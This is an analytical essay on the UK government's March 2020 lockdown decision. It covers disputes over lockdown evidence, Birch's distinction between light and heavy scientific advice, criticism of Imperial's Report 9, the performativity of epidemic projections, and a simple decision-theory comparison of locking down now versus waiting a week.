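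Winsberg's group wrote in May 2020 that they could find no peer-reviewed paper demonstrating that universal lockdown works against any epidemic. Van Basshuysen and White list a dozen papers that found an effect, at least two of them peer-reviewed and out by early May. They also defend a study that compared California with a "synthetic California", a weighted mixture of states that locked down at least five days later or not at all. The study found 126 to 220 fewer cases per 100,000 people in the real California. Winsberg's group objected that deaths in the two had begun to diverge too early for the lockdown to be the cause. Van Basshuysen and White reply that the researchers had also run a version that forced the two death rates to be equal for the first 13 days.

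None of this could have helped Johnson on 23 March. At the time, SAGE had evidence from Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore, which it had noted on 25 February, that strict measures could bring R down to about 1. This was real evidence, but Hong Kong and Singapore also traced contacts intensively, and SAGE had already advised that tracing would be useless once the virus was spreading widely in Britain.

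Winsberg's group wrote that American deaths connected with layoffs might already be "in the same ballpark" as deaths from the virus. Their source, a LinkedIn article, gave an expected total of 41,067 such deaths, which was 31% of the Covid deaths then projected up to August. Its worst case was 84,872 deaths, or 63%, and it assumed 47 million people out of work. Unemployment peaked at about 23 million.

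Van Basshuysen and White have the stronger argument in most of these exchanges, but they insist that they meant only to show that this case against lockdowns rests on errors, not to defend lockdowns. They agree that lockdowns did devastating harm, especially to the poor. The critics are left with two sound points, that restrictions need justifying and that in March 2020 the government had no estimate of what it was asking people to give up.

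### Laying out options and recommending one

Ministers cannot meet a duty to know enough unless their advisers give them information in a usable form. Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes "normatively light" from "normatively heavy" advice. Advisers giving light advice describe what would probably follow from each option, and which options would be effective for a given goal, without endorsing any of them. Advisers giving heavy advice recommend what to do. Light advice still involves values, since somebody has to decide which options to include, but it leaves the most important judgements to ministers.

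Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that "SAGE does not recommend policy", but Birch finds recommendations in its papers. The minutes of 5 March said that "the science supports" isolating cases and their families, and shielding the vulnerable about two weeks later. A draft discussed on 10 March described using only some of the possible measures as "ideal", which in context was advice against using them all. Any accusation that the modellers engaged in advocacy on 16 March should therefore take into account that SAGE had recommended the opposite policy the week before, in more cautious language.

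Report 9's statement that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time" is, as Birch says, heavy advice. It expresses what he calls a mixed judgement, which depends on both scientific facts and values. The factual part is that under the best mitigation, patients would need many times the available intensive care beds. The value part is that this would be worse than closing schools for about two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. A light version would have said that if the government was not willing to let hospitals be overwhelmed, suppression was the only strategy modelled that could prevent it.

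The team did not estimate the social and economic effects of suppression, beyond writing that they "will be profound", so the word "viable" is hard to defend. A strategy can fail because a country will not tolerate its effects, and the team had examined only one kind of failure. Given the aim of protecting hospitals, it had grounds for ruling out mitigation, but not for saying that suppression was worth the harm it would cause.

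Heavy advice creates what Birch calls an accountability gap. Voters can remove ministers but not scientists. If scientists weigh hospitals against schooling, and ministers say only that they followed the science, nobody answers to the public for that judgement. Birch thinks this is a good reason to keep advice light in normal times.

In an extreme emergency he allows an exception, which he models on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders may break ordinary moral rules to avert a catastrophe. An adviser may say "do this now" when three conditions hold:

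- The adviser justifiably believes that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
- Setting out the options neutrally would not reliably lead ministers to take that action.
- The outcome would be bad enough to override the normal duty to keep decisions accountable.

Birch thinks that the advisers met all three conditions on or around 16 March, but he was writing before the Inquiry published its evidence. That evidence makes the second condition doubtful for Report 9 itself. The slides that Ferguson's team sent on 14 March, which compared the two strategies, were light advice. If Ferguson is right that ministers saw them the next morning and made the basic decision that day, then light advice was enough to bring about the policy without the sentence in the published paper.

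The exception is easier to justify for 3 to 13 March, when officials had the projected deaths in writing and were not acting on them. Yet in his email to Number 10 on 10 March, Ferguson kept to the normal rule and left the choice of mitigation to ministers, though Birch's argument would have let him break it.

The exception is also risky, because advisers can be sure and wrong. SAGE believed on 5 March that strong suppression would only cause a worse epidemic in the autumn. Birch thinks this belief was unjustified, because it assumed that no vaccine, treatment, effective contact tracing or lasting change in behaviour would arrive in time. An instruction to ministers based on it would have done great harm. As a safeguard, he proposes that advisers who recommend one option also describe the circumstances in which ministers would regret taking it. Ministers would have regretted closing schools,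 for example, if most people had already had the virus without noticing, because children would have lost their schooling for nothing. The advisers should then have explained why it would have been extraordinary to bet on that.

Birch applies the same reasoning to September 2020, when SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures and the government adopted one, working from home. He thinks a single plain recommendation would have been harder to evade. He may be right, but Johnson knew a short lockdown was on SAGE's list, and the Treasury strongly opposed it. Clearer wording would have made the refusal more visible, which is good for accountability, but it might not have changed the decision.

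### Recht's charge

Recht goes further than Birch and calls Report 9 "more an advocacy document than a scientific report". In his view, the team described a better future under an untested policy, declined to estimate any harm except deaths and pressure on hospitals, and used its scientific standing to sway the public. The team said effects on education and the economy were outside its expertise. He writes that many readers took this to mean that such harms did not matter enough to model.

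The strongest defence of Report 9 begins with two warnings that an advocate would have left out. It said that distancing might have to stay in force for most of two years, and that nobody knew whether suppression was possible in the long term. These are the two best arguments against the policy it favoured. Epidemiologists would not have been more honest if they had invented figures for lost schooling. Estimating that harm was a job for other people, but SAGE had no socioeconomic experts to do it, according to *Bespoke science*, a study of pandemic advisory committees. Leaving out the conclusion would not have been neutral either, because a scientist who expects a quarter of a million deaths under the current policy and publishes only a table has also made a choice about values.

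This answers the criticism of the calculation but not of the conclusion's wording. The team could have printed every number and still written its conclusion as a conditional. They were in a hurry, and Whitty and Collet-Fenson (2021), in *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies*, describe the tension between speed and detailed work as unavoidable, but making the conclusion conditional would have taken almost no time.

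Recht makes a stronger argument at the end of his essay, where he says that forecasts let people dodge the moral consequences of their decisions. This is Birch's accountability gap, and it is mainly a criticism of ministers. The government had a reason for its choice, which was that it would not let the hospitals collapse, and it could have defended that choice as its own.

### Projections that change behaviour

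Publishing a projection can change what people do, which makes it hard to test the projection against what happens. Philosophers call this performativity. Economists have long known it from markets, where forecasting a bank's failure can cause it. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, identify three routes by which Report 9 could have altered the epidemic: scientists' advice, ministers' decisions, and the choices of individuals who read about it and stayed at home.

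They regard the effects on advice and policy as well documented. The Inquiry's evidence has since weakened that claim for the published paper, though not for the slides and emails that came before it. They admit the effect on individuals is more speculative. People cut their contacts sharply before the order of 23 March, but they had also heard Johnson's appeal and seen the news from Italy, and nobody can separate these influences.

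The figure of 510,000 deaths was conditional on nobody responding to the epidemic, so the change of policy does not make it wrong. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare it with a doctor's warning that a patient will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking and drinking. If the patient gives up and survives, the doctor was not mistaken, but the patient's survival does not confirm the warning either. Likewise, the number of deaths under the changed policy cannot confirm the figure of 510,000.

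Individuals' reactions cause a worse problem, because they can make a projection wrong even when the government does exactly what the modeller assumed. CovidSim's results depend heavily on the share of community contacts that remains under general distancing, which Report 9 assumed was 25%. If a graph of intensive care demand far above capacity frightens people, the true share may fall to 15%, and the projection for that policy will be too high because people believed it.

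In principle a modeller can allow for the effect of a forecast on people's behaviour. Suppose that 100,000 people will die if nobody publishes a figure, and that fear prevents one death for every two in the published figure. Publishing 100,000 then leads to 50,000 deaths, and publishing 50,000 leads to 75,000. Only a figure of about 66,700 comes true. Economists were already working on such calculations in the 1950s. But the modeller has to know how strongly people will react. Nobody knew this in March 2020, and the reaction may change as people grow tired or stop trusting the experts.

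Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging models partly by whether they changed an epidemic for the better. They also say modellers must never build or choose a model for its effect, a rule they call "no wishful modelling". The rule is essential, because otherwise a modeller could justify exaggeration by the lives it saved. Performativity could also become an excuse for any forecast that fails. It could not excuse Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths, because fear of the virus should have made the real total lower than he expected. The real total was twice as high.

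### How a model becomes "evidence enough"

Tim Rhodes and Kari Lancaster, who interviewed modellers about March 2020, ask how circumstances turned a model into evidence that people in government could use. As Engelmann and colleagues summarise their account, a model becomes "evidence enough" in a particular situation, through the dealings and growing alarm of the people involved, rather than by reaching a fixed level of accuracy.

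This fits the record well. In February, SAGE took CovidSim's output as an argument against the strongest measures, but similar output seemed decisive in mid-March, when people were far more alarmed. Robert Evans, whom Engelmann and colleagues also discuss, is more critical. He thinks that in those weeks SAGE and the government waited for a degree of certainty that suits science but is much higher than they needed to take precautions.

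Rhodes and Lancaster explain why people came to treat the model as sufficient. Evans and Winsberg's group disagree about whether it was. Evans thinks the government demanded too much evidence, while Winsberg's group thinks it demanded too little. A small calculation shows that more epidemiology would not settle that disagreement.

### Act now or wait a week

Suppose a government can lock down today or wait a week for better data. The virus is either severe, killing 0.9% of the people it infects, or about as mild as the swine flu of 2009, killing 0.01%. If it is severe, locking down today limits the first wave to a million infections. Waiting a week raises that to four million, because infections double every three and a half days. If it is mild, the government will lift the lockdown after a week or never impose it, and most people will catch the virus either way.

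| Decision | Severe virus | Mild virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock down today | 9,000 deaths | About 5,000 deaths and a needless week of lockdown |
| Wait a week | 36,000 deaths | About 5,000 deaths and no lockdown |

Acting today saves 27,000 lives if the virus is severe and wastes a week of everybody's freedom if it is mild. The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the virus is severe, and *L*, the number of deaths that somebody would consider as bad as the wasted week. Acting today is better if *p* × 27,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L* / (27,000 + *L*).

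| A needless week of lockdown is as bad as | Lock down today if the chance of a severe virus is above |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 deaths | 4% |
| 3,000 deaths | 10% |
| 27,000 deaths | 50% |
| 513,000 deaths | 95% |

Scientists can try to estimate *p* and the 27,000, and in March 2020 they disagreed about both. In its minutes of 3 March, SAGE treated an IFR of 1% as a worst case, while Ferguson thought it likely. Imperial assumed that infections doubled every five days, but researchers at Manchester thought the doubling time in Europe was closer to three days, according to *Epidemic interventions*, a paper on the theory of outbreaks. In this example, a week's delay leads to about 15,000 more deaths if infections double every five days and 36,000 if they double every three.

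No data can determine *L*. Two people who agree on every number in the first table can choose differently because one of them cares more about liberty, or about children missing school. Demanding 95% certainty, roughly the standard people often attribute to criminal courts, implies that a needless week of lockdown is 19 times as bad as 27,000 deaths (last row). Winsberg's group never named a percentage, and would object that rights should not be converted into deaths and traded. But anyone who sets a high standard of proof in an epidemic accepts some number of deaths as a result, and should be willing to look at that number.

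By 16 March, the evidence from Italian hospitals, flights from Wuhan and the London School's estimate showed that the virus was very unlikely to be mild. If *p* was 90%, waiting made sense only if you considered a wasted week at least as bad as 243,000 deaths. In this simple case, uncertainty about the evidence was not a good reason to delay.

But the table has only two rows, and choosing them is also a value judgement. It leaves out less drastic measures, such as asking people to work from home, which might have been enough in early March. It also leaves out never locking down, so anyone using it has to assume that lockdown is right if the virus is severe. Ministers had no estimate of what months of lockdown would do to work, schooling and health, which they would have needed to test that assumption.
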